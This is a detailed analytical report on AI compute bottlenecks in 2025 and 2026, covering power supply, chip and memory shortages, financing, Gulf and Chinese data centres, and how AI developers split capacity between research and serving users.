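G42's yearly share would therefore fill little more than the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE. If the site could use only that share, filling 1 GW would take about five years, whereas Epoch AI expects the last 800 MW to take 13 months. Oracle could shorten the wait by bringing chips from its own allowance, and newer chips that each draw more power would also fill the site sooner. At this power per chip, even the national allowance would fill only about 1 GW a year. A company that moved to the UAE to escape a power shortage could have too few chips to use the power available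 there.

In return for the chips, the UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres, according to the Reuters report *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). Critics in Washington still feared that Chinese companies would get hold of the chips or rent them through cloud services. If the US government shares that worry, it can withhold licences from a site that already has all the power it needs.

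### Model weights and political pressure

Anyone who steals a model's weights (its parameters) can run it without paying to train it. IFP argued that the most capable models would become targets for countries such as China and would be safer in the United States, where the intelligence agencies have more resources and the legal power to respond to attacks. It also warned that AI companies were ill-equipped to stop sophisticated thieves anywhere, so keeping a data centre in the United States gives limited protection unless the facility is secure.

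IFP had two other reasons for wanting frontier training in the United States. The country with the largest clusters would capture much of the economic value, and its government could better oversee how companies develop the models. IFP said policymakers might therefore want to reserve new American power for training and let serving move abroad. Under that policy, a domestic power shortage would limit serving first, though users would notice little if foreign sites opened in time.

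### The Iran war as a test

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026. In March, Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* reports that the strikes disrupted banking and payments, and that Iran published a list of 29 technology targets in the region. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target.

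Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), published two days after a ceasefire on 8 April, concluded that even a long conflict would probably not derail the growth of AI computing. It rated the risk to Gulf data centres as medium to high, but doubted that the region would ever have hosted more than about 10% of the world's AI data centres. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE were aiming for 8–10 GW in total, according to CSIS. That is about a third of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025, but would be a much smaller share by the time it was built.

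Epoch AI was more concerned about losing Gulf investment. It suggested that companies plan data centres in the Gulf partly to attract investors there, whose AI investments reportedly total as much as $300 billion. A long interruption to oil exports would leave those investors with less to spend, wherever the data centres were. But Gulf investment in AI is tens of billions of dollars a year, while worldwide AI capital spending may soon exceed $1 trillion.

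The war also made other foreign locations less attractive. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut off a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas and raised gas prices in Europe and Asia by about 70%. American prices hardly moved, because the country's export terminals were already full. Epoch AI thought a 10–20% rise in total costs could stop some planned projects. If electricity is 7–15% of a site's cost and its price rose as much as gas did, the total would rise by only 5–10%, which most projects could probably afford.

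Later events mostly support Epoch AI's view of the buildout. American sites kept growing, and work on the first phase in Abu Dhabi continued. In May, *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) called it misguided to treat the strikes as the end of the region's AI ambitions. Amazon's cloud chief told CNN, in an interview carried by Egypt Independent, that he was as optimistic as ever about long-term investment there. CSIS reports that a $20 billion data centre partnership between Brookfield and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund is going ahead, though one deal can't show whether the Gulf's total investment has held up.

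The plan for the rest of the campus may change. In September, sources told Reuters that the UAE would probably replace the single 5 GW site with a network of smaller ones around the country, some of them underground, with air defences and extra backup power. G42 said work was progressing as planned but that it kept the details under review. The National reports that in October a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards warned that data centres could become targets if fighting resumed.

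A dispersed design would remove what made Abu Dhabi most useful for frontier training, a very large block of power in one place. Fast fibre could connect the sites, since the UAE is small compared with the 4,800 km ring in Epoch AI's design. But each site would need its own grid connection, cooling and backup generators, which would reduce the UAE's advantage in speed. Serving would be less affected because it does not require a single campus.

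### Which work moves more easily

Training can run far from users, but security makes it harder to move abroad. A site that trains a frontier model holds its unreleased weights. Generating rollouts is the easiest work to split between data centres, but each site that does it needs a new copy of the weights with every update, which exposes the company's newest model. Experiments on small models carry much less risk, so a company could move them first.

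Serving a model abroad also exposes its weights, but the model is usually already on the market and will soon be replaced by a newer one. Distance is a minor obstacle for chatbots, even from Abu Dhabi, because a signal can reach New York in about 55 milliseconds. The law can matter more, since governments and regulated companies may insist on keeping their data in their own countries. This leads developers to serve models from foreign sites even when power is available at home.

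The public plans for Stargate UAE fit this pattern. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said the finished 1 GW cluster could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced models. G42 describes it as part of a network of AI hubs linking the country with Asia, Europe and Africa. The plans don't rule out training, but by EPRI's forecast the first 200 MW of computing equipment would be too small for a frontier training run. The full gigawatt would be about enough for one in January 2028, though Epoch AI expects the largest American site to have more than twice that capacity by May 2028.

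A foreign data centre that only serves users can still help training if it takes over users whom the company would otherwise serve from American data centres, because that frees American power for training. Stargate UAE would free little American power if it mainly brought AI to Emirati agencies and firms that don't yet use it.

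## Whether power or chips run short first

Stargate UAE may have power before it has the chips to use it, while some American companies have reported buying chips they don't have the power to run. More electricity speeds up AI only where a company already has the chips and money to use it, or could get them quickly.

### Signs of each shortage

| Sign | What it suggests | Other possible reasons |
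|---|---|---|
| Delivered chips wait in warehouses | Power is short | The building is late, or the buyer took early delivery to keep its place in the queue |
| Sites with power sell at high prices | Power is short | Buyers are also paying for permits and finished buildings |
| Companies defer chip orders for lack of sites | Power is short | They expect weaker demand or better chips |
| Powered halls stand empty | Chips are short | The owner lacks customers or money |
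| Memory makers sell out far ahead | Chips are short | Customers order more than they need |
| Rents for working chips rise | Either | Demand has jumped |

Rising GPU rents don't show whether chips or power are running short. The hourly rent also covers power, cooling and the building, so it rises whenever working capacity is scarce. Dylan Patel told the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026 that an H100 cost its owner about $1.40 an hour over five years, and that some AI developers had agreed to pay as much as $2.40 for two to three years. With unlimited supplies of newer chips, the H100 would have been worth about $1 an hour by then. Patel blamed the higher price on both limited chip production and slow deployment.

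A better test would compare the price of a chip without power with the price of a powered building without chips. A power shortage should raise the price of the building and lower the price of the chip, and a chip shortage should do the reverse. Companies rarely publish these prices, so most of the public evidence comes from executives and analysts, nearly all of whom have a commercial interest.

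### Chips without power in 2024 and 2025

Mark Zuckerberg said Meta would probably build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. Because he was talking about cluster size, Meta could have had enough power across all its sites for every chip it owned and still have been unable to build the cluster he wanted. He also had a reason to stress energy, since Meta needs utilities and regulators to approve its projects.

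In late 2025, Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, was asked on a podcast about the chance of a computing surplus in the next two to three years. According to Techzine's *Satya Nadella*, he said the bigger problem was power, together with finishing buildings fast enough near a power supply. Without both, a company might have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". Redmond Magazine's *Generation AI* (2025) quotes him at greater length. He added that this was his problem today, and that he had no trouble getting chips but lacked "warm shells", meaning buildings ready to receive them.

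This is fairly strong evidence about Microsoft, because a company gains little by admitting that expensive hardware is idle. But Nadella was also answering a fear of overbuilding, and investors would rather hear that chips are idle for lack of power than for lack of customers. He did not say how many chips were idle. A lack of electricians or permits can also delay a building. Redmond Magazine suggests that Microsoft slowed its data centre construction earlier in the year because it lacked power. The slowdown may instead have come first and left Microsoft short of finished buildings months later.

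### The case for chips in early 2026

Early in 2026, Elon Musk forecast that the industry would soon make more chips than it could turn on. He was also promoting data centres in orbit, which make sense mainly if power on Earth is hard to get.

Patel argued the opposite on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March, saying that the bottleneck had moved from chip packaging to power and data centres and was now moving back to chips. A chip factory takes two to three years to build, while a data centre takes less than one, and Amazon has finished some in eight months. Chipmakers had also been increasing AI production by shifting capacity from phones and personal computers. Patel thought there was little left to shift, because Nvidia was already the largest customer of both TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes its processors, and SK Hynix, a South Korean memory maker.

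Patel's clearest example of data halls short of chips was Google, which designs its own AI chips (TPUs). It couldn't get enough of them made to fill its data centres, so it also installed large numbers of Nvidia GPUs. Google asked TSMC for more capacity, Patel said, and learned it could have perhaps 5–10% more for 2026. Google was short of its preferred chip but could buy another, so this is only weak evidence that powered halls stood empty.

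Patel also said that data centre delays at Microsoft, Amazon, Google and several smaller cloud companies had kept some of them from delivering all the capacity they had promised. Even on his account, companies were short of both chips and ready buildings in March.

For the end of the decade, Patel expects the limit to come from ASML, the Dutch company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. These use light to print the finest patterns on wafers, the discs of silicon from which manufacturers cut chips. He estimates that the chips for 1 GW of Nvidia's Rubin systems need about 2 million passes through such a machine, each pass exposing one wafer. A machine handles 75 wafers an hour and works 90% of the time, so

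machines per gigawatt a year = 2 million ÷ (75 × 8,760 × 0.9) = about 3.4

Patel rounds this to three and a half. He expects about 700 machines to be in use by 2030, enough for 200 GW of chips a year if they made nothing else.

If only half of ASML's machines worked on AI chips, they could still make enough chips each year to use 100 GW, more than three times the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025. Chips would run short first only if new power could grow almost as fast. Patel thinks it can. But if S&P Global Energy's much lower forecast for on-site generation is right and grid connections stay slow, American companies could run out of power well before ASML's machines limited their chip supply.

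Memory could become the limit much sooner than the EUV machines. By Patel's figures, a gigawatt of Rubin systems needs about 170,000 memory wafers, three times the number of the most advanced processor wafers. He expected memory makers to double or triple their prices again. His company sells data on both chips and data centres, so it doesn't clearly gain from whichever runs short first, but it gains if customers think supply is hard to follow.

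### Idle racks and sold-out memory in late 2026

By autumn, there was new evidence of both shortages. Singh (2026), in *Explained*, cites a Business Insider report based on internal Amazon emails. According to the report, Amazon's cloud division expected to receive about $5 billion of Nvidia's GB300 racks in August and about $3 billion a month after that. It was storing some equipment in warehouses until power was available.

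These sums are for deliveries, and nobody outside Amazon knows what share of the racks is idle. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On* makes this point and quotes Amazon's defence that keeping finished hardware close to deployment is "best business practice". At about $3 million a rack, the price implied by Epoch AI's estimate for the previous generation, $3 billion a month buys 1,000 racks, which hold 72,000 GPUs and draw up to 142 MW. At that rate, Amazon would receive about 860,000 GPUs a year, and it plans to install two million more Nvidia GPUs over 2027 and 2028, or about a million a year. The monthly deliveries therefore look like Amazon's ordinary purchases, with an unknown share waiting for power.

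Amazon can afford to leave some racks idle for a while. Under Epoch AI's cost model, leaving $5 billion of racks idle for six months wastes $0.6 billion, and Amazon reportedly plans to invest $220 billion this year. A company might well accept that loss to avoid missing its turn for chips, so a warehouse full of idle racks can also mean that the buyer expects chips to be scarce.

The Week's *Data centers* reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies may complete only half of planned data centre capacity in the near term. In New Mexico, Oracle took legal steps to protect itself against a project's delay or cancellation after regulators blocked the gas pipeline that would have supplied it. Developers also face worker shortages and local opposition, so electricity accounts for only some of the delays. First-time developers control almost half of the planned American capacity, and they may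 fail for reasons other than electricity.

Chipmakers' results in November showed little sign that customers were deferring orders, as they should have been if power were holding back the whole industry. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers' inflated expectations* reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $96.2 billion to $107.6 billion and that AMD, its main rival in GPUs, could not meet demand. Micron, an American memory maker, had already contracted more than 75% of its supply for its 2027 financial year. SK Hynix has predicted a memory shortage through 2030. Memory makers benefit when customers fear a shortage, so Micron's signed contracts are better evidence than SK Hynix's forecast.

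Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned that several chipmakers may be counting on the same orders from the same few customers, and that companies can deploy new data centres only so fast. If he is right, a chip shortage could suddenly turn into a surplus. OpenAI's interest in giving this warning is mixed, because suppliers who doubt future demand have less power to raise prices but may also build fewer factories.

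So far Musk's forecast has been right about some of Amazon's chips but not about the industry as a whole. Chipmakers were still selling everything they could make, and buyers were still competing for it.

### Whether money runs out first

Financing could stop growth before either power or chips do. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic, which announced in November 2025 that it would invest $50 billion in American computing. At the time, Anthropic's annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI has since identified nearly $50 billion of debt linked to the plan.

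Most of this borrowing goes through companies created for a single deal. One of them can borrow $34.5 billion to buy more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems. Anthropic leases the systems for five years, and its payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic defaults, the chip company Broadcom covers the losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. Lenders charge 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt and 8.5% on the unguaranteed $4.5 billion, which is repaid last. Under similar arrangements supported by Google, developers borrowed $15.2 billion to build five data centres for 1.43 GW of computing equipment.

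Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the binding constraint in the near term. The $4.5 billion is the best evidence, because those lenders accepted the risk of an Anthropic default without a guarantee. But Anthropic is a favourable case, because its annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026 and few borrowers can offer lenders similar growth. Most of the money also depended on guarantees from larger companies, which can't guarantee unlimited debt.

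The Information, by contrast, says capital has become the main bottleneck. The claim appears in its introduction to a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out AI chips and need outside money to buy them. It is more convincing for such companies than for the largest developers. Fakti.bg reports that CoreWeave's interest bill reached $846 million in the third quarter of 2026 and that its chief executive ruled out expanding regardless of cost. Shares in IREN, a similar company, fell 42% in a month as investors worried about its debts.

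Even the largest buyers have less spare cash than before. In June, Epoch AI projected that combined capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

Money also explains shortages at OpenAI and Anthropic that might look physical but that more power plants would have done little to prevent. Patel said suppliers refused to sign deals with OpenAI for about four months because they doubted it could pay, then changed their minds after it raised a large sum. Anthropic signed fewer contracts than it could have because its CEO, Dario Amodei, did not want to risk bankruptcy if revenue fell short. Revenue then grew much faster than planned, and Anthropic had to turn to providers it would previously have avoided.

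### Power without enough chips in China

In China, AI companies can get cheap electricity more easily than advanced chips. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a national programme that moves computing to western regions where electricity costs less. Inner Mongolia has signed about $27 billion of AI computing projects. But Nvidia can't legally sell its best AI chips in China, so developers rely heavily on domestic ones, especially Huawei's Ascend series.

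Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 170 MW of computing equipment, with as much computing capacity as 81,000 H100s. Epoch AI puts this at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, which had about 946 MW in early November. The difference has two parts:

14 times the computing capacity = 5.6 times the power × 2.6 times the computing per megawatt

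Weaker chips thus explain the smaller part of the gap, and Horinger's lower power use explains the rest. A chip shortage may be one reason the site uses so little power. Epoch AI assumes that about 76% of the rack space is in use, based on a reported figure for the surrounding area. A chip shortage would leave racks empty in finished buildings, but so could weak demand. Cheap electricity also did not make Horinger unusually quick to build. The first building opened 20 months after workers began clearing the land.

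Horinger isn't China's largest site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes another site in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by ByteDance. It has 221 MW of power and computing capacity equivalent to 123,000 H100s, about 11% of Colossus 2's. Epoch AI expects it to reach 700 MW in the third quarter of 2027. The Next Web's *A Chinese AI lab just built a giant data centre* cites a Bloomberg report that the developer Z.ai has partly opened a 1 GW hub for training its GLM models, using only Chinese chips. Its rival DeepSeek reportedly plans a site of similar size. Neither company has confirmed this, but the reports suggest that Chinese developers expect to get power on the scale of the largest American sites.

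They would get less computing from it. At Horinger's ratio, 1 GW of equipment would match about 480,000 H100s, compared with 1.2 million at Colossus 2's. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, so the practical gap is probably wider.

Huawei also makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, which it considers very generous. Even then, its chips' total computing power would fall from 5% of Nvidia's to 2%. The think tank favours keeping American export controls, but Epoch AI's figures imply an even larger gap. Epoch AI finds that Huawei is short mainly of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use. Nvidia has 73 times as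 much of it in 2026 and gets nearly three times as much computing from each gigabyte, a combined gap of roughly 200-fold. By 2028, Epoch AI expects an 11-fold gap in memory and a ninefold gap in computing per gigabyte, or about 100-fold overall.

China's experience shows that plentiful electricity is of limited use without chips. It is weak evidence about which is scarcer in the United States, because export controls caused much of China's chip shortage and American companies don't face them at home. Cheap power can make up for inefficient chips to some extent. At Horinger's efficiency, a site would need about 2.4 GW of equipment to match Colossus 2. China may be able to supply that much power to one place, but Huawei would still have to make the chips.

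### Differences by company, region and year

| Company or region | Period | What ran short | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Late 2025 | Buildings with power | Nadella gave no numbers |
| OpenAI | About four months before early 2026 | Suppliers' confidence that it could pay | Patel is the only source |
| Anthropic | Early 2026 | Contracted capacity, after cautious planning | Patel is the only source |
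| Google | Early 2026 | Its own TPUs | It could use Nvidia's chips instead |
| Amazon | Autumn 2026 | Power at some sites | The idle share is unknown |
| Smaller cloud companies | Autumn 2026 | Affordable finance | Investors' mood can change quickly |
| China | 2026 | Advanced chips and memory | Much of the evidence comes from outside estimates |

The evidence suggests that power and buildings were a tighter limit than chips for the United States as a whole in late 2025. In 2026, chips and memory were scarce across the industry, while power shortages held back particular companies and sites. Forecasts for 2030 differ too much on new power supply to settle whether power or chips will run short then.

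The difference matters for frontier training because a developer can move chips more easily than power. If chips are scarce, it can send its chips to the site of its largest run and leave other sites short. It can't use spare electricity at other sites for that run unless it splits the run across them. It is not publicly known whether the idle chips at Microsoft and Amazon were meant for training or for serving models, and the two companies rent computing to customers who do both.

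## How companies divide limited capacity between research and users

The argument that an electricity shortage mainly limits deployment depends on AI companies protecting their research when capacity is short. Companies rarely explain how they choose between research and users, but their spending gives some evidence.

### The value of the last megawatt

The choice is an allocation problem. Suppose a company could earn more by using one of its research megawatts to serve customers. It should move that megawatt, and then consider moving the next. Each move makes a further one less attractive, because the company gives up its least promising experiments first and serves its best-paying customers first. It should stop when

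value of the last megawatt in research = value of the last megawatt in serving

The same reasoning shows which activity should lose more in a shortage. Let *r* be how quickly the value of a megawatt rises as research loses capacity, and *s* the same for serving. For a small cut,

research's share of the cut = *s* ÷ (*r* + *s*)

If *s* is three times *r*, research should bear three quarters of the cut. A company that values research very highly overall may therefore still cut it first if its least useful experiments are worth little. The final training run is harder to shrink, because less power means a later or weaker model. The revenue lost by cutting service depends on which users are affected, since free users bring in nothing immediately and business customers who pay per use bring in a great deal.

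Competition for the best model raises the value of research. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45% in the third quarter of 2026, a third of the previous quarter's rate, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*. Daily use of Codex, OpenAI's competing programming tool, had risen tenfold since early August. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) partly blames the slowdown on a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals'. If he is right, a company that neglects research soon loses customers too.

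Mowshowitz also takes Anthropic's share prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones. A company that believed this would value research far more than its present sales could justify.

Revenue, computing contracts and the risk of losing customers all give a company reason to allocate capacity to users. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* reports that Anthropic has committed to nearly $900 billion of computing through 2045. Its customers, however, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, and some who leave during a shortage may never return.

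### A worked shortage

The following example uses invented figures. A company has 5 GW, of which 0.5 GW goes to the final training run, 2 GW to other research and 2.5 GW to serving. It then loses 1 GW.

| What the company does | Final run | Other research | Serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loss | 0.5 GW | 2 GW | 2.5 GW |
| Protects all research | 0.5 GW | 2 GW | 1.5 GW (down 40%) |
| Shares the loss equally | 0.4 GW (down 20%) | 1.6 GW (down 20%) | 2 GW (down 20%) |
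| Protects only the final run and shares the rest | 0.5 GW | 1.56 GW (down 22%) | 1.94 GW (down 22%) |
| Protects the final run and serving | 0.5 GW | 1 GW (down 50%) | 2.5 GW |

When a company loses 20% of its capacity, protecting all research doubles the cut to users from 20% to 40%, because serving them takes half of the total. Protecting only the final training run, which needs a tenth of the total, raises the cut elsewhere from 20% to 22%. Reducing that run to 0.4 GW instead would make a 100-day run take 125 days. A company in a close race therefore has good reason to spare its final run, and the harder decision is how to divide the cut between experiments and customers.

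A power shortage usually delays new capacity rather than removing existing capacity. Suppose the company already has 4 GW, divided in the same proportions, and is waiting for a fifth gigawatt. If it keeps those proportions during the delay, every activity gets 20% less than planned but keeps what it has now. To give research its planned 2.5 GW, the company would have to cut serving from 2 GW to 1.5 GW, taking away a quarter of the capacity customers already use. Few companies would do that willingly. They might find it easier to give research most of the new capacity as it arrives and let customer demand outgrow the capacity left for serving.

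### What companies spend on each use

Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its computing in 2024, using documents that OpenAI gave investors that September and journalists later saw. OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion on training and $1.8 billion on inference. Its accounts also showed $1 billion for research computing, but it was spreading that cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the actual research spending $2 billion and inference 26% of the $6.8 billion total. If the period was three years, inference's share was 23%.

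The documents used projections for the last quarter of the year. They also presumably left out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products, so serving users took a larger share of all the computing used for OpenAI's models than the documents indicate.

Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models OpenAI released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. For the largest, GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Under these assumptions, the run would cost between $0.13 billion and $1.2 billion. Epoch AI's central estimate for all the final runs together is about $0.5 billion, or 10% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on training and research. Even the highest estimate for GPT-4.5 is only 24% of that budget, though the smaller models would add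 a little more.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) extended the comparison to MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their research computing bills when they sold shares in Hong Kong. To estimate the cost of each released model's final training run, they converted its operations into chip-hours, allowing for the share of peak speed the chips achieved, and multiplied by a price per chip-hour.

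| Developer | Period of spending | Research computing | Final runs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The share of peak speed and the price of a chip-hour are uncertain, so Denain and Wu drew 50,000 random combinations from plausible ranges. MiniMax's result is the least certain because it depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02. They estimate that the model cost $18 million, with a 90% range of $5 million to $51 million. At the top of that range, it alone would account for 36% of MiniMax's research computing. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, with a range of 6% to 24%.

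These are shares of spending, and final runs probably take a larger share of computation than of spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often, because jobs fail and researchers stop to study results. Spending is the more useful measure for power, because a chip reserved for an experiment takes up part of a site's capacity even when it is idle.

The best evidence for 2026 comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before its initial public offering. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, from Tom's Hardware, calculates that serving paying customers took at most 27% of the company's computing bill in the first half of the year, down from 44% a year earlier. Free access to Claude took at most another 7%. The remaining 66% or more went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

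How OpenAI divided its computing budget in 2025 is less certain. Epoch AI cites a projection that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on research and training that year. It also reports that OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which implies about $17 billion for 2025. If the two figures cover the same kinds of cost, research and training took a little over half of the 2025 budget.

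| Company and period | Computing bill | Research, including final runs | Serving, including free users |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | 74% | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $17 billion | About 54% | Up to 46% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.33 billion | At least 51% | Up to 49% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | At least 66% | Up to 34% |

Serving did not exceed research in any of these periods, although many forecasters expected serving to need at least as much computing as training. The two companies seem to have moved in opposite directions, OpenAI towards serving and Anthropic towards research, so no standard split applies to the whole industry.

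The smaller the share of capacity a company uses for serving, the more its users are hurt if it protects research when capacity is lost. With Anthropic's proportions for early 2026, the company in the worked example would have about 1.7 GW for serving. Losing 1 GW while protecting research would cut serving capacity by almost 60%, which few businesses could survive for long.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI have responded to scarcity

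Anthropic told investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". Its half-yearly computing bill grew by $6.6 billion between early 2025 and early 2026. Despite the shortage, about 70% of that increase went to research and internal use, about 20% to serving paying customers, and the rest to free access.

Anthropic seems to have protected its research, but it did not take capacity from its customers to do so. Its spending on serving them more than doubled. Tom's Hardware suggests that a lack of supply held that spending down, so the shortage probably left Anthropic unable to meet some demand.

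Anthropic appears to have valued research very highly. In the first half of 2026, it had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion serving paying customers, so it earned almost $7 for each dollar spent serving them. If it could have sold more at the same prices, each dollar it kept in research cost it up to $7 in immediate sales.

The accounts show that research got most of the new capacity, but Anthropic probably turned away much less than $7 of business for each dollar it spent on research. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* explains that many customers pay for what they use, but individuals can also pay a fixed monthly subscription. When subscribers want to use Claude more, they add to demand but not to revenue, except by being less likely to cancel. A company also needs enough serving capacity for busy hours, so some extra capacity would sit idle at other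 times. Anthropic was also earning six times as much from each dollar of serving as a year earlier, and better software may explain much of that change.

Anthropic eased the trade-off between research and users in the third quarter by paying more for capacity. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts its computing and infrastructure bill for the quarter at nearly $10 billion, up from $5.6 billion in the second quarter (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). According to Asianet Newsable, about $5 billion of capacity came from short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than multi-year contracts. Revenue rose to $17 billion, but the company returned to an operating loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Revenue per dollar of computing fell from about $2.10 to $1.70.

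A company that can rent more computing should do so until another megawatt for either research or serving users would be worth no more than its rent. The shortage then reduces the company's profits before it reduces either activity. But the extra capacity has to come from someone else, because higher rents don't lead to new power plants or chips within a quarter. Epoch AI judged in May 2026 that most AI computing probably does not go to frontier AI, so leading developers can still outbid other users, though not indefinitely. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* concluded that even record spending was not buying enough computing to meet all demand.

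Competition may lead an AI company to choose a smaller final training run so that it can release a model sooner, even when it has the capacity for a larger one. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less computation for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, although the total for GPT-5, including experiments, was probably greater. OpenAI could have trained GPT-5 with more computation, but that would have taken longer, and Epoch AI believes the company chose not to wait because of market pressure. Epoch AI gives no indication that electricity was the reason.

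### Anthropic's deals with SpaceX

In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent computing capacity from SpaceX at Colossus and Colossus 2, the data centres xAI had built to develop its Grok models. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), the price is $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with lower fees in the first two months while the capacity came online. The prospectus also states that SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2.

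Further deals followed until October. Forlini reports that they are worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Tom's Hardware puts the price at about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once SpaceX delivers the full capacity, which it expects to do in December. At Dylan Patel's figure of $25–40 million per megawatt for SpaceX's prices, that would pay for roughly 0.9 to 1.5 GW. Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 in late November was 1.246 GW. Even allowing for the older site, a very large part of SpaceX's capacity would then be serving a competitor.

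The deals fit the allocation model, except that the megawatts moved between companies. SpaceX apparently expected to earn more by renting them out than by using them itself, while Anthropic was earning up to $50 million per megawatt by Patel's figures. SpaceX also kept enough for Grok 5, which is consistent with reserving capacity for its frontier run first and renting out the rest. There is no public evidence that SpaceX gave up experiments to make room for Anthropic, and it may have built more than it needed at the time.

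Anthropic urgently needed more computing at least partly because of customer demand. At a developer conference in May, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that rapid growth had sharply increased its need for computing, according to a New York Times article quoted by Parekh in *AI*. But Anthropic manages its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and it has not published how it divides it. Even if all the rented chips were used to answer customers' requests, the deals could help research by freeing other chips.

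### Limits on moving capacity

A company cannot always move capacity to the activity where it is worth most. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, and software written for one of these chip families does not run equally well on another. Forlini reports that Anthropic has built a system that assigns each job to suitable chips across its cloud providers, which the company says took years of significant investment. A developer without such a system may have spare chips that it cannot use for the work it most wants to do.

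Networks and location make it harder to move capacity from serving users to training than the other way around. A training campus can serve users, although its fast internal network is then largely wasted. Cutting service at small, scattered sites may free capacity only for rollouts and experiments, unless the company has already linked those sites for pretraining. Data laws can also require a company to do some of its serving in a particular country.

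Supply contracts mostly fix how much a company pays and leave it to decide how to use the chips. Anthropic owes Google at least $114.5 billion and Amazon at least $110 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. If customer demand weakened, Anthropic could give the chips to research at little extra cost because it would already be paying for them. If demand stayed weak, those payments would cause a severe cash problem.

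Suppliers can also change how much computing a company has to divide. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell computing to Anthropic while developing competing AI products, and Anthropic warns investors that they could put their own needs first. If one of them ran short of power, it might therefore cut Anthropic's computing before that of its own researchers. Forlini reports that Anthropic is trying to reduce this dependence by leasing data centres through other partners and installing its own chips.

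The SpaceX capacity is the easiest for Anthropic to lose. Once the initial periods end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. A frontier run often takes about 100 days, so SpaceX could give notice at the start of a run and take the chips back before it finished. Anthropic could save the run and resume it at another site, but only if it had enough suitable chips there. It would be safer to use this capacity for experiments, rollouts and some serving, and keep frontier runs on longer contracts.

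## What a power shortage does to AI services and adoption

If a company keeps its frontier training runs and most of its experiments going during a power shortage, it has to stretch the chips left for serving users. Most ways of doing this lead people to use AI less, but not to stop using it.

### From missing megawatts to lighter use

Suppose a 200 MW serving site gets its power six months late. The provider has fewer working chips than it planned, but demand keeps growing. The provider can rent other capacity or take some from research. If that isn't enough, requests start to queue at busy hours.

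The provider can then save energy by answering more slowly. Chips process many users' requests together in a batch, and a larger batch uses less energy per answer but usually makes each user wait longer. *Where Should Agents Live?* (2026) cites measurements on H100 chips in which energy per answer fell by a factor of about 3.5 when the batch grew from 4 requests to 64. Large providers presumably run big batches already, so they have less energy to save this way.

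A provider can also save power by giving users a smaller model by default, though they then get weaker answers and may not know why. Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* estimates, partly from published prices, that small models use 5 to 7 times less energy per token than frontier models.

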